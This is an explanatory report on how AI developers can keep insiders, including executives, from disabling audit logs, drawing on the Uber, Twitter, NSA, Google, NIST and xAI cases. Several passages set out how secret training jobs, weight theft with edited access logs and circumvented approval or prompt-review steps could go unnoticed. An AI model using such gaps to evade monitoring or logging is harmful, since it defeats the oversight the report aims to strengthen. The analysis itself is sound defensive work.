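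Indirect traces like these would help detect some abuses at an AI developer more than others. A stolen model should be easier to spot than stolen case files, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, a hundred times the size of the spike that Berulis saw. But a secret training job need not send any data out of the building, and would show up mainly in the use of machines. A fine-tuning job that ran for two days on 64 chips of a 100,000-chip cluster would use about 0.004% of the cluster's capacity for the month. Nobody would notice that on a bill, but some researchers propose systematically comparing each machine's hardware use with the logs.

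A company also has fewer outsiders entitled to question it than a federal agency does. An inspector general, GAO and Congress oversee the NLRB, and federal employees who unlawfully destroy records can go to prison for up to three years, as House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats reminded agencies in their November letter. Berulis had an official channel for his disclosure, however well the law protects him in practice. Even so, the public still did not know 20 months later whether anyone had given the March 3 instruction.

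If Berulis is right that only the cloud provider, Microsoft, had more control than the tenant owner, Microsoft may hold records of accounts and machines that nobody at the agency or DOGE could have erased. Those records might answer some of the remaining questions. GAO's published method for its NLRB review consisted of access forms, interviews with agency staff and login records, with no mention of asking the provider. An AI developer that rents its computers also has a provider with records outside the developer's control, which could at least confirm how many machines were running and when. But the provider keeps those records for billing, may delete them on its own schedule, and may be reluctant to volunteer them against a large customer. A developer that owns its data centers has no such provider, so its executives control the usage records as well as the logs.

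## Security chiefs who answer to executives: Uber and Twitter

At the labor board, Daniel Berulis could see that records were missing but had no power over anyone who might have removed them. A company's chief security officer has much more power, and typically runs the central log and its alerts, leads the response to a break-in, and can order an administrator to switch a recorder back on. But the chief executive usually appoints the officer, sets the security budget, and can dismiss them at will. At Uber, the security chief hid a data breach from a regulator while the chief executive knew about it. At Twitter, the security chief says he tried to tell the board about poor controls and lost his job.

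### The breach that Uber recorded and hid

Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was then investigating the ride-hailing company over a 2014 data breach. On November 4, 2016, Sullivan testified to the FTC under oath about Uber's security. Ten days later, a hacker emailed him to say he had copied Uber's database.

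The hackers got in much as another had in 2014, according to Judge McKeown's opinion for the appeals court in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). They found login keys in Uber's program code and used them to open its storage on Amazon's cloud service, where they took the names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. The stolen data included records on about 57 million users and drivers, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

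Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug-bounty program, which rewarded outside researchers for reporting security flaws and had a nominal limit of $10,000. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had never taken any. A lawyer on Sullivan's team testified that he pointed out the error and that Sullivan told him the wording would stay.

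The team kept a detailed record in a shared document called the Preacher Central Tracker. An FBI agent's affidavit, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020), quotes several entries. In one, the team noted that Sullivan had just testified on this topic. Another gave the team a "common story" to tell colleagues who would have to change access keys across the company, and its first line was "This investigation does not exist." The tracker later helped convict Sullivan, but for a year nobody outside the circle that knew about the breach appears to have read it.

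Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, was in that circle. Sullivan texted him at about 1:28 a.m. on November 15, soon after learning that license numbers might be exposed, and they spoke for about five minutes. In his reply, quoted in MPR News' *Former Uber executive charged with paying 'hush money' to conceal massive breach* (2020), Kalanick already discussed treating the matter as a bug bounty. He wrote that "resources can be flexible in order to put this to bed" and that the team should document it tightly. Sullivan later told him the hackers had signed.

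The two sides disagree about who else knew. The FBI agent believed that nobody else in senior management had known the details, and prosecutors say Sullivan kept the breach from all the lawyers handling the FTC case. Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Kalanick approved the payment and that 31 employees besides Sullivan knew of the incident, including the in-house lawyer who managed the FTC case. If they are right, more than 30 people kept quiet for a year, which is evidence against expecting a secret to leak once enough employees know it.

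The secret came out after Uber replaced Kalanick. In September 2017 the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked for a briefing. Sullivan's staff drafted an accurate summary, but Sullivan removed the admission that the hackers had taken data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan, and told the FTC and the public that November. Khosrowshahi had the authority to open the old files and little reason to protect the people who had written them.

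### What a security chief can be convicted of

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and misprision. This form of obstruction means corruptly trying to impede a federal agency's proceeding that the defendant knows about. Misprision means concealing a felony that the defendant knows someone else has committed.

Sullivan argued on appeal that he had not caused Uber's silence, because he had told its chief executive about the breach. Judge McKeown rejected this in a footnote, partly because the law did not support it. Telling the chief executive therefore may not protect a security chief from conviction, at least when the company owes a regulator the information. Sullivan also argued that he had no personal duty to inform the FTC. The court did not decide whether that could be a defence, since the jury must also have found that he caused Uber to break its own duty.

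On the second charge, he argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The court held that access is authorized only if the person has permission at the time.

That reasoning would be little help against an executive who plans ahead. Suppose an AI developer's chief executive approves a secret training job before it starts. The engineers then have permission, so there may be no computer crime for the security chief to conceal. If no agency is investigating the company, there is also no proceeding to obstruct. A security chief who removed the job's machines from the central log would probably commit neither of Sullivan's offences, although other laws might apply, especially if the job itself were illegal. The case also doesn't require a company to keep a log.

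Prosecutors asked for Sullivan to serve 15 months in prison, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). Judge William Orrick imposed three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Sullivan's lawyers say the judge accepted that the payment helped to solve the problem and was not a cover-up. The government's lawyers dispute that reading in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026), quoting Orrick's warning that the next such defendant would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis". The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for June 29.

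Prosecutors never charged Kalanick. At the sentencing, Orrick called him "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not been charged, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. The prosecutor declined to answer. The case therefore gives a security chief a strong reason to refuse an order to deceive a regulator, but does much less to deter a chief executive from giving one.

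Sullivan told the court that he now advises other security chiefs to demand transparency from their companies and to quit if they are ignored. Quitting would keep them out of a cover-up, but it would also let the chief executive pick a more compliant successor. Unless the departing officer tells somebody why they quit, the log would be no better protected than before.

### Zatko's account of Twitter

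Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known former hacker called Mudge, in November 2020, partly in response to a hack earlier that year. He reported directly to the chief executive. In 2022 he made a whistleblower disclosure to the US authorities. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data Security at Risk* (2022) lists the disclosure and more than 40 exhibits. Unlike the Uber evidence, Zatko's account has not been tested in a criminal trial.

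After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Zatko worried that an employee who sympathized with the rioters might manipulate Twitter. He tried to restrict access to the production environment, the live systems that run the service, but soon concluded that this was impossible because every engineer had access. CNN (2022) quotes his disclosure: "There was no logging of who went into the environment or what they did." If he is right, an engineer would not have needed to tamper with a log to hide what they did there.

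Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, told the Senate in September 2022 that about 4,000 employees, roughly half the company, had far too much access to user data. He said an employee could plausibly take over the accounts of every senator in the room, according to SAN's *Whistleblower Zatko to Senate*.

A security chief could hardly fix this alone, because closing off the live systems would have changed how the engineers worked. Parag Agrawal was chief technology officer for most of Zatko's time at Twitter, and became chief executive, and therefore Zatko's boss, in November 2021. In the disclosure, as published by The Stack, Zatko's lawyers suggest that Agrawal was defensive about many of the problems because he had caused or allowed them in his previous job.

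Zatko says Agrawal and his lieutenants repeatedly discouraged him from giving the board a full account, KTVZ reported. According to the disclosure, executives also had him brief directors orally instead of in writing, and told him to present selected data that gave a false impression of progress. If this account is accurate, the directors had the formal access to their security chief that governance experts recommend, but not the information they needed.

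In January 2022 Zatko began to document what he called fraud, and Twitter's chief compliance officer opened an investigation. The disclosure alleges that on January 18 Agrawal lied about Zatko's efforts. Agrawal fired Zatko the next day, and the company immediately cut off his access to its systems. Companies routinely cut off access when they dismiss someone, but this also stops a whistleblower from gathering evidence.

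Twitter said it had dismissed him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Twitter security under scrutiny after former executive turns whistleblower*. The company called his allegations a "false narrative" full of inaccuracies and said his timing was opportunistic. It also said engineers needed a business reason to use the live systems, and that product changes had to pass review and record-keeping checks. This answers only part of his claim, because a company can record every change to its code without recording who looked at its users' data.

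The timing of the dismissal is only weak evidence for Zatko. A new chief executive may replace a security chief within weeks because the work is poor, and a dismissed executive has a motive to blame the boss. But Agrawal both judged Zatko's performance and was a subject of his complaint, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight to give Agrawal's judgement.

### A second boss for the security chief

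A company can make its security chief less dependent on the chief executive by having that person also report to the board. Many listed companies already do this for internal audit, the department that checks their accounts and controls. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have such a department and requires the board's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to meet periodically with the internal auditors without management. Under the profession's standards, the board should also approve the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit.

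At an AI developer, the security chief could regularly send the audit committee a list of the machines missing from the central log and the name of whoever approved each exception. If Zatko is right about Twitter, letting executives edit the list first would defeat most of its purpose. The security chief would also need a protected right to meet directors alone and send them documents that no executive had approved.

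If Twitter had needed the board's consent to remove its security chief, Agrawal would have had to justify Zatko's dismissal to the directors beforehand. They could have asked Zatko for his side, though they might still have agreed with Agrawal. An executive can also keep a security chief in the job but cut the budget or move the logging team elsewhere, so a consent rule would need to cover those decisions too.

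Some evidence suggests that such arrangements can work. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, found that the company had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer, to whom her department partly reported, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead, and the board fired the chief financial officer that month. Without that route, she would have had to take her findings to the people responsible for the fraud or to someone outside the company.

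Other evidence on reporting to the board is less encouraging. Internal auditors at Wells Fargo reported to a board committee throughout the years when the bank's employees opened possibly millions of accounts without customers' permission. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), Norman, Rose and Rose tested reporting lines in experiments with internal auditors. The auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than to management, and they gave the committee lower estimates of the risk. This is understandable, because an auditor who bypasses managers usually still has to work with them afterwards.

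Security chiefs also have a conflict of interest that internal auditors mostly avoid, because auditors are not supposed to run the systems they check. A security chief often runs the log and would have to report a gap in it as a failure of their own department. Sullivan had just testified about the kind of weakness the hackers exploited. He kept the breach from Uber's general counsel, and he might well have kept it from an audit committee too. A separate reporting line to the board would be safer with someone who tests the log but does not run it.

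The board must also be able to survive a dispute with the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. A developer could give the power of consent to a body outside ordinary management, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, though that body would need its own source of information about the logs.

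### Protection for staff who see logging removed

An engineer who maintains the logging agent is unlikely to meet the audit committee and depends more on whistleblower law. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury. A security engineer who guards the weights probably qualifies, but an infrastructure engineer might have to argue in court that the law covers them. The definition does not include contractors.

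The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. A missing log by itself rarely proves such a danger. The second ground may be more useful, because the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer commits in its framework to logging access to weights, an employee who sees someone switch off the log may have a violation to report. Employees have less protection if the framework is vaguer. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role, but it also requires them to have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law.

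SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but not calls to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. An engineer can therefore reach the board without going through the chief executive. However, the engineer may not stay anonymous for long if only five people could have noticed that the log was off.

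If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A developer that fired someone for poor performance the day after a report would need good records of the problem from before the report.

Federal law has more gaps. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could cover false statements to investors about security but not every decision to stop logging. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would suit these employees better. It would also protect contractors and cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. The bill does not appear to have become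 law by early December 2026.

Even that bill is better suited to reports of theft than to reports of a secret training job, because a chief executive who has the company's own model retrained is not stealing it. An engineer who reported the job would probably have to rely on the bill's other main grounds, a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. The engineer would need some evidence of the job's purpose to show a reasonable belief in either, and the missing log might have been the best place to find it.

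## Two-person control of administrators at the NSA and Google

By the time an engineer reports that someone has switched off a log, the log already has a gap. Dual authorization can prevent the gap, because a command to stop logging has no effect until a second authorized person approves it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced a two-person rule in 2013, after a contractor who had worked as an administrator leaked many of its secrets. Google has built its own version into the software that runs its data centers. Both organizations aimed these rules at people acting alone, not at leaders who could give two people the same order.

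### What the NSA carried out after Snowden

Edward Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii as a contractor, first as a system administrator through Dell and then, from the spring of 2013, through Booz Allen Hamilton. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents he had taken.

That month the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for its system administrators. In August he said the agency would cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate much of their work.

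These promises became part of a program of 40 security measures called Secure-the-Net. In June 2015 the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them. Congress still required an audit, which the Defense Department's inspector general published as *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

The DoD Inspector General's auditors visited four sites and examined seven measures concerning people with privileged access. They found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two in part, and had not effectively carried out the other three.

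Two-person control was one of the partial successes. emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016), a post on a national security blog, had described the new rule as requiring two parties to be present for certain functions. The measure the auditors examined covered entry to data centers and machine rooms, not the commands administrators typed. A second person in the room makes it harder to plug in a drive or remove a disk unobserved, but an administrator can work over the network without entering the room. The auditors also found unlocked server racks inside the rooms at three of the four sites.

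The NSA had made less progress in controlling what administrators did at their keyboards. It had not fully installed the technology it planned to use to oversee privileged users, and had not extended a stricter login procedure to all its high-risk users.

The agency also could not show that it had fewer privileged users. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had cut the number of its system administrators, and the auditors confirmed that it removed privileges from people who did not need them. But before the leak the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, and it no longer had the manually kept spreadsheet it had used for its first estimate. In the summer of 2013 it withdrew many users' access and made them reapply by email. It then reported the resulting number as a reduction, but the auditors thought that number should have been the baseline for measuring any reduction.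 The number of privileged users rose steadily afterward. The published audit omits the figures, so outsiders cannot compare them with Alexander's 90%.

The NSA replied that it had moved fast because the threat was urgent, and called its progress "a good news story". The need for speed is a fair excuse for untidy records in the summer of 2013, but a weaker one for telling Congress two years later that partly implemented measures were complete. The committees learned that the measures were incomplete because auditors could enter the machine rooms, check the racks and interview the administrators.

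### How a machine at Google refuses an administrator

Google controls the commands administrators run as well as the rooms they enter. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, described how an engineer could take down a service by mistyping a cluster's name and shutting down the wrong one, or by shutting one down maliciously. A second approver could catch either. Google estimates that the approach could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated, which probably made the expense easier to justify than the risk of a rare malicious insider would have.

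One part of this system is a program called the Tool Proxy. If an engineer wants to stop a job on Google's machines, the process goes like this:

1. The engineer types the command on a workstation, which sends it to the proxy instead of the server.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the group of administrators.
3. The policy marks the command as sensitive, so the proxy waits for approval from someone in a separate group of lead administrators.
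4. If a lead approves, the proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

The command does not run without that approval. The engineer cannot bypass the proxy, because the server refuses direct connections. Unlike an office rule that two people must agree, this technical control does not depend on the engineer remembering, or choosing, to ask. The proxy also logs the checks it performs, so an attempt to stop a logging agent would leave a record even if the lead refused to approve it.

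Many Google engineers used to have a shell, a command line that lets its user run almost anything on a machine. Google logged the shell commands and used software to search the logs for malicious behavior, but it acknowledges that such detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". Most staff no longer have shells on the machines that run Google's services. If they need to run an unusual command, they submit it to a proxy that a security team runs, and another authorized person must review it before it runs. Engineers who need wider rights can ask to join a privileged role, usually for less than a day, and someone else must approve the request.

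An engineer who cannot stop a logging agent might try to replace it with a version that records less. Google's defense against that kind of change is Binary Authorization for Borg, which it described in a white paper (Google, 2019). Borg is Google's job scheduler.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the check works. At least one other engineer must approve the changed code. An isolated build system then builds the program from the code and signs a certificate that lists the program's sources and fingerprint. When someone submits the program to run as a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy for that service. If the job complies, the controller starts it and issues a cryptographic credential, which the job needs to get data from other services. Otherwise, Borg refuses to start it, even if the person who submitted it normally has the right to deploy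 that software.

The settings that start a job go through the same review as the code, so an engineer could not quietly add a setting that turns off recording. This review would not necessarily have prevented Anthropic's eleven-month gap, because the flag that caused it was sent with individual requests.

The policy for each service is also code, and changing it requires a review. But a service that handles no sensitive data, or has an approved exception, can have a looser policy or turn the check off. Google also looks at least once a day for running jobs that break their policy, and alerts the team that owns the service. These alerts would work well for an honest mistake, but less well if the team had decided to break the policy. In an emergency, staff can override these controls, and one person can act alone if a fault locks Google out of its machines, but Google logs what they do.

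The exception that matters most for AI is the "iterative development of machine learning code". Google says that human review before deployment does not suit this work and that it uses other controls, which it does not describe. Researchers may change their training code many times a day, and waiting for a colleague's review each time would slow them badly. A secret fine-tuning job would look much like this work. Google's strongest published controls therefore protect finished services better than they protect the experiments that produce new models.

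### What the US standard requires

NIST's catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, contains most of these ideas as separate items. US federal agencies must use the catalog, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Anthropic says its security program incorporates standards from the catalog but doesn't list which ones. NIST groups systems by how much harm a failure would do (low, moderate or high) and recommends a baseline, or minimum set of controls, for each group.

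| Control | What it requires | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Document which duties different people must perform, and set access rights to match | Moderate, high |
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorized people must approve certain commands or actions | None |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protect log records, settings and tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion | Low, moderate, high |
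| AU-9(2), separate storage | Store log records on a physically different system from the one they describe | High |
| AU-9(4), restricted administration | Let only a chosen subset of privileged users manage logging | Moderate, high |
| AU-9(5), dual authorization for logs | Two people must approve moving or deleting certain log records | None |

A central log store meets the requirement in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* if it runs on different machines from the ones it logs. AC-5, as worded in STIGViewer's *Separation of Duties*, requires documentation that at least gives an auditor a list of duties to compare with people's actual access rights.

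Dual authorization for deleting logs is optional, as the list from Open Security Architecture shows. A federal agency could follow every recommendation for its most sensitive systems and still let a log administrator delete records alone.

AU-9(5) covers moving or deleting existing records but doesn't cover commands that stop new ones from being written. An agency would also have to apply AC-3(2) to its logging commands to cover those. NIST lets each organization choose which commands AC-3(2) applies to, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, so an agency can truthfully claim to have dual authorization while one person can still switch off a logging agent. AU-9 does protect log settings, as STIGViewer notes, but only from people without authorization, and the administrator who runs the log is authorized.

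### Two administrators with one boss

The case for two-person control assumes that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than misconduct by one. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states this assumption openly. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on where the misconduct starts.

Suppose that each of two administrators has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given year, and that neither one's conduct depends on the other's. The chance that both misbehave is

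1% × 1% = 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that they share a superior who has a 1% chance of ordering misconduct, and that each administrator would comply with probability 50%, again independently. The chance that the order comes and both comply is

1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25%, or one in 400.

The joint risk from orders is 25 times higher, even though each administrator would defy the boss half the time.

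A second administrator still reduces the combined risk from private misconduct and orders about sixfold, from about 1.5% to about 0.26%. An estimate that counted only private misconduct would show a hundredfold reduction, from 1% to 0.01%. Each additional approver only halves the risk from orders, so it would take seven people in all to bring that risk below 0.01%.

The ratio depends on the numbers assumed. If the superior had only a 0.04% chance of giving an order, the risk from orders would fall to 0.01%. But the two decisions to comply are probably not independent, because an approver may find it easier to comply after seeing a colleague do so. If the second administrator complied 90% of the time after the first had agreed, the risk from orders would rise to 0.45%.

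The US military's two-person rule has had the same limit for decades. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but the rule does not require them to judge whether the president was right to order the launch.

Nobody has good data on how often technology executives order this kind of misconduct, and informed people disagree. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, considered whether executives at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models might have the weights stolen. He guessed there was about a 6% chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would think it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights within the next year. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that executives were unlikely to agree to this, at least until AI became far more capable. Neither gave much evidence. The arithmetic above doesn't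 settle which guess is better, but it does show that how often executives order misconduct matters more than the honesty of individual administrators, which is the focus of most vetting.

### Choosing the second person

NIST suggests rotating the people who approve requests, which makes it harder for an administrator to rely on a friend for approval. Rotation does little against an order if all the approvers work for the person who gave it.

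Two-person control works better when the approver is in a different reporting line from the administrator. Suppose a cluster administrator reports to the head of infrastructure and the approver reports to the security chief. If the head of infrastructure orders both of them to stop a log, the security chief may support the approver in refusing. If that lowered the approver's chance of complying from 50% to 5%, the chance that both comply would fall from 0.25% to 0.025%.

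The two reporting lines still meet at the chief executive, so this arrangement constrains a department head more than the chief executive. At a small developer, the lines may meet just one level above the administrators, even though the approvers would still formally belong to different teams.

An approver also has to be able to refuse in practice, and Google says the system "is of little value" if people cannot say no. It warns that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or "someone standing over their desk". Google suggests letting approvers raise a decision with a security or investigations team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. The prospect of an audit could make both people think harder before they agree.

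Approvers can share equipment as well as a boss. Google points out that the people in an approval system often use the same kind of centrally managed workstation. An attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several and act as both requester and approver. The administrators who manage those workstations might be able to fill both roles without attacking anything. For very risky operations, Google recommends that the requester also confirm the request on a separate, hardened phone.

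Two-person control can bind the chief executive only if at least one approver comes from outside the company. Since 2010, ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's address system, has been unable to use the system's master signing key unless at least three outside volunteers help to unlock it. They meet in person, normally four times a year, at one of two secure sites. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one of these meetings by several days, which did no harm because the organizers had allowed plenty of time.

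An AI developer could not run its cluster if outsiders had to approve routine administrator requests, because they would need to understand the requests, keep commercial secrets and answer at night. Outsiders could approve a few decisions that should be rare anyway, such as removing a group of machines from the central log or deleting records early. Daily requests for such changes would themselves be a warning sign.

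The approval requirement must also be hard to remove. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes a version for organizations that use Google's office software, which a super administrator can turn on or off in the settings. If one person can turn the requirement off, it doesn't restrain that person. Inside Google, changing a policy needs its own review, so an engineer acting alone can't remove the requirement. A chief executive could still order one employee to change the policy and another to approve the change. An outside approver can block that order only by holding something the company needs and cannot replace, such as part of a key or control of the storage that holds a copy of the log.

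### Delay and routine approval

Two-person control takes time every day, but its benefits against insiders are rare and mostly invisible. If 200 engineers each made five requests a day, and each request took an approver two minutes, the approvals would take about 33 hours of staff time daily. The requesters would also have to wait, often for much longer than two minutes. NIST advises organizations to consider the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response. Google also lists as drawbacks the cost of maintaining the proxies, the danger that a broken proxy will block everyone, and resistance from engineers who would rather connect directly.

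When busy approvers receive too many requests, they approve them without careful review. An approver who has seen a thousand legitimate requests from colleagues has little reason to study the next one, and the log of approvals would look the same whether or not anyone had read the requests.

Google requires fewer approvals, which leaves approvers more time to question each request. Its proxies let administrators run harmless commands, such as listing how much capacity a job is using, without approval. It has also replaced many open-ended tasks with narrow tools that can each do only one thing. People now receive special access to its most critical services so rarely that a security team reviews every case afterwards.

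The request should also be specific enough that the approver knows what will happen, such as a single command to restart a machine. Someone who lets a colleague join a privileged role for eight hours does not know what the colleague will do in that time, and can judge only whether the stated reason sounds plausible. A company could test whether its approvers read requests by occasionally submitting one they ought to refuse.

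### What AI developers disclose

The leading developers apply two-person control mainly to model weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* lists two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls, and describes it as an established practice borrowed from other security-conscious organizations. An approval gives the employee access for a limited period, so it is more like Google's temporary roles than Google's approval of single commands. Anthropic says the rule makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account will reach the weights. It should be effective at this, since the attacker would also have to fool a second person.

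Anthropic now also requires additional reviewers for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. This may matter more for logs than the rule on weights does, because a change to what the logging agent collects would probably pass through one of these repositories. To avoid slowing work down, Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Fatigue and fear of offending a manager won't affect Claude's reviews. But the company's leaders decide what Claude checks and which changes count as routine, so it cannot be an approver independent of them.

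These rules also cover only the developer's own staff. Habryka argues that a cloud company's executives could give a team physical access to the machines that hold Claude's weights, and that the team could hide this by making small changes to the access logs. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud it uses. His colleague said that the standard did not cover theft ordered by a cloud company's executives. Both statements can be true, because the standard excludes people with enough access to count as sophisticated insiders. Habryka objects that few readers would guess that "insider" includes another company's executives.

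OpenAI's AccessManager, an internal service from 2024 that sends requests to approvers, allows strict or flexible rules for each resource. It uses GPT-4 to suggest the narrowest role that would meet an employee's need, and people check the suggestion. This is sensible because employees who don't know which role they need tend to ask for a broad one. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention AccessManager, but OpenAI still lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had reduced standing privileges in its research environments and was improving its collection of security logs. It reported that the wider program, largely aimed at containing its models, had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

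In these accounts, neither company says whom the approvers report to, how often they refuse, or whether a second person must agree before someone stops a logging agent. Some of these details would help an attacker, but the refusal rate would not help much. Publishing it would give outsiders a first indication of whether approvers scrutinize requests at all.

xAI had a review process that at least one person managed to avoid. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt, or standing instructions, of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In its statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific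 response on a political topic. It acknowledged that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes.

xAI reversed the change and promised new checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). This suggests that xAI's earlier review was closer to an office rule than to a technical control like Google's, since Borg would not have run an unreviewed setting. It was the second such episode in three months. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for adding, without asking, an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

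Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible for the May change. The company did not name them either, so outsiders could not tell whether an employee had acted alone or at a superior's request. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, which lets anyone question a change, provided the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

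Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok's strange answers were public. A change to what the company logs would not have shown up in Grok's answers.

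## Who decides when records are deleted: Google's chats and Wall Street's rule

Two-person control applies when somebody gives a command, but records can be deleted automatically when a retention period ends, and an executive may have chosen that period years earlier. For well over a decade, Google let many of its employees' chat messages expire after 24 hours, and it continued to do so for more than two years after the US government sued it. American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, don't have this choice because their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets how long they must keep their business messages and restricts how they store them.

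### Google's 24-hour default

Google's employees use the company's own chat program, which has a setting called history. The Justice Department described this setting in a 2023 motion asking a court to penalize Google. Google generally kept a chat for between 30 days and 18 months if history was on, and deleted it after 24 hours if history was off. The default was off, and employees could change the setting themselves.

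Most companies may delete routine chats as soon as they like, and doing so saves storage and limits what a thief can steal. In the US, a general duty to preserve evidence begins once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. The company then normally issues a litigation hold, an instruction to employees to keep anything relevant. Google issued holds but left chats set to delete after 24 hours by default. An employee under a hold had to notice that a conversation had become relevant to the case and turn history on before the messages expired. Google could have turned it on centrally for everyone under a hold. The Justice Department filed its case about Google's search business in October 2020, but the automatic deletion continued until February 8, 2023.

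A group of states suing Google trace the default to a 2008 memo by Kent Walker, then its general counsel. In a January 2025 motion, quoted in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, they allege that Walker mentioned "significant legal and regulatory matters" in the memo and announced that chats would be off the record. They also allege that company training recommended such chats over email because Google did not retain them. These are one side's claims about Google's motives, but the memo's timing suggests that lawyers helped choose the default.

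Senior staff used the setting too. Pandu Nayak, a vice president in charge of search, testified that he had asked people to turn history off before or during chats, and that he was trying to follow company policy. The Justice Department quoted this in its closing slides at the search trial, along with testimony from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai acknowledged knowing that the default applied even to employees under a litigation hold, and added, "This was not an area I was focused on." If that is right, he left in place a default he had inherited and never had to order any deletions, so an investigator looking for a recent order to destroy evidence might have found none.

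Three federal judges have considered the missing chats. James Donato, who heard the game company Epic's lawsuit over Google's app store, was the only one to impose a penalty. After a hearing with witnesses, he found in March 2023 that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant chats, and he ordered it to pay the legal costs of the dispute. At the trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic.

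The trial produced worse evidence. In its July 2024 order leaving the verdict in place, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described a widespread understanding inside Google that employees should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation. It also described how Pichai and others had improperly claimed attorney-client privilege, which shields requests for legal advice from disclosure.

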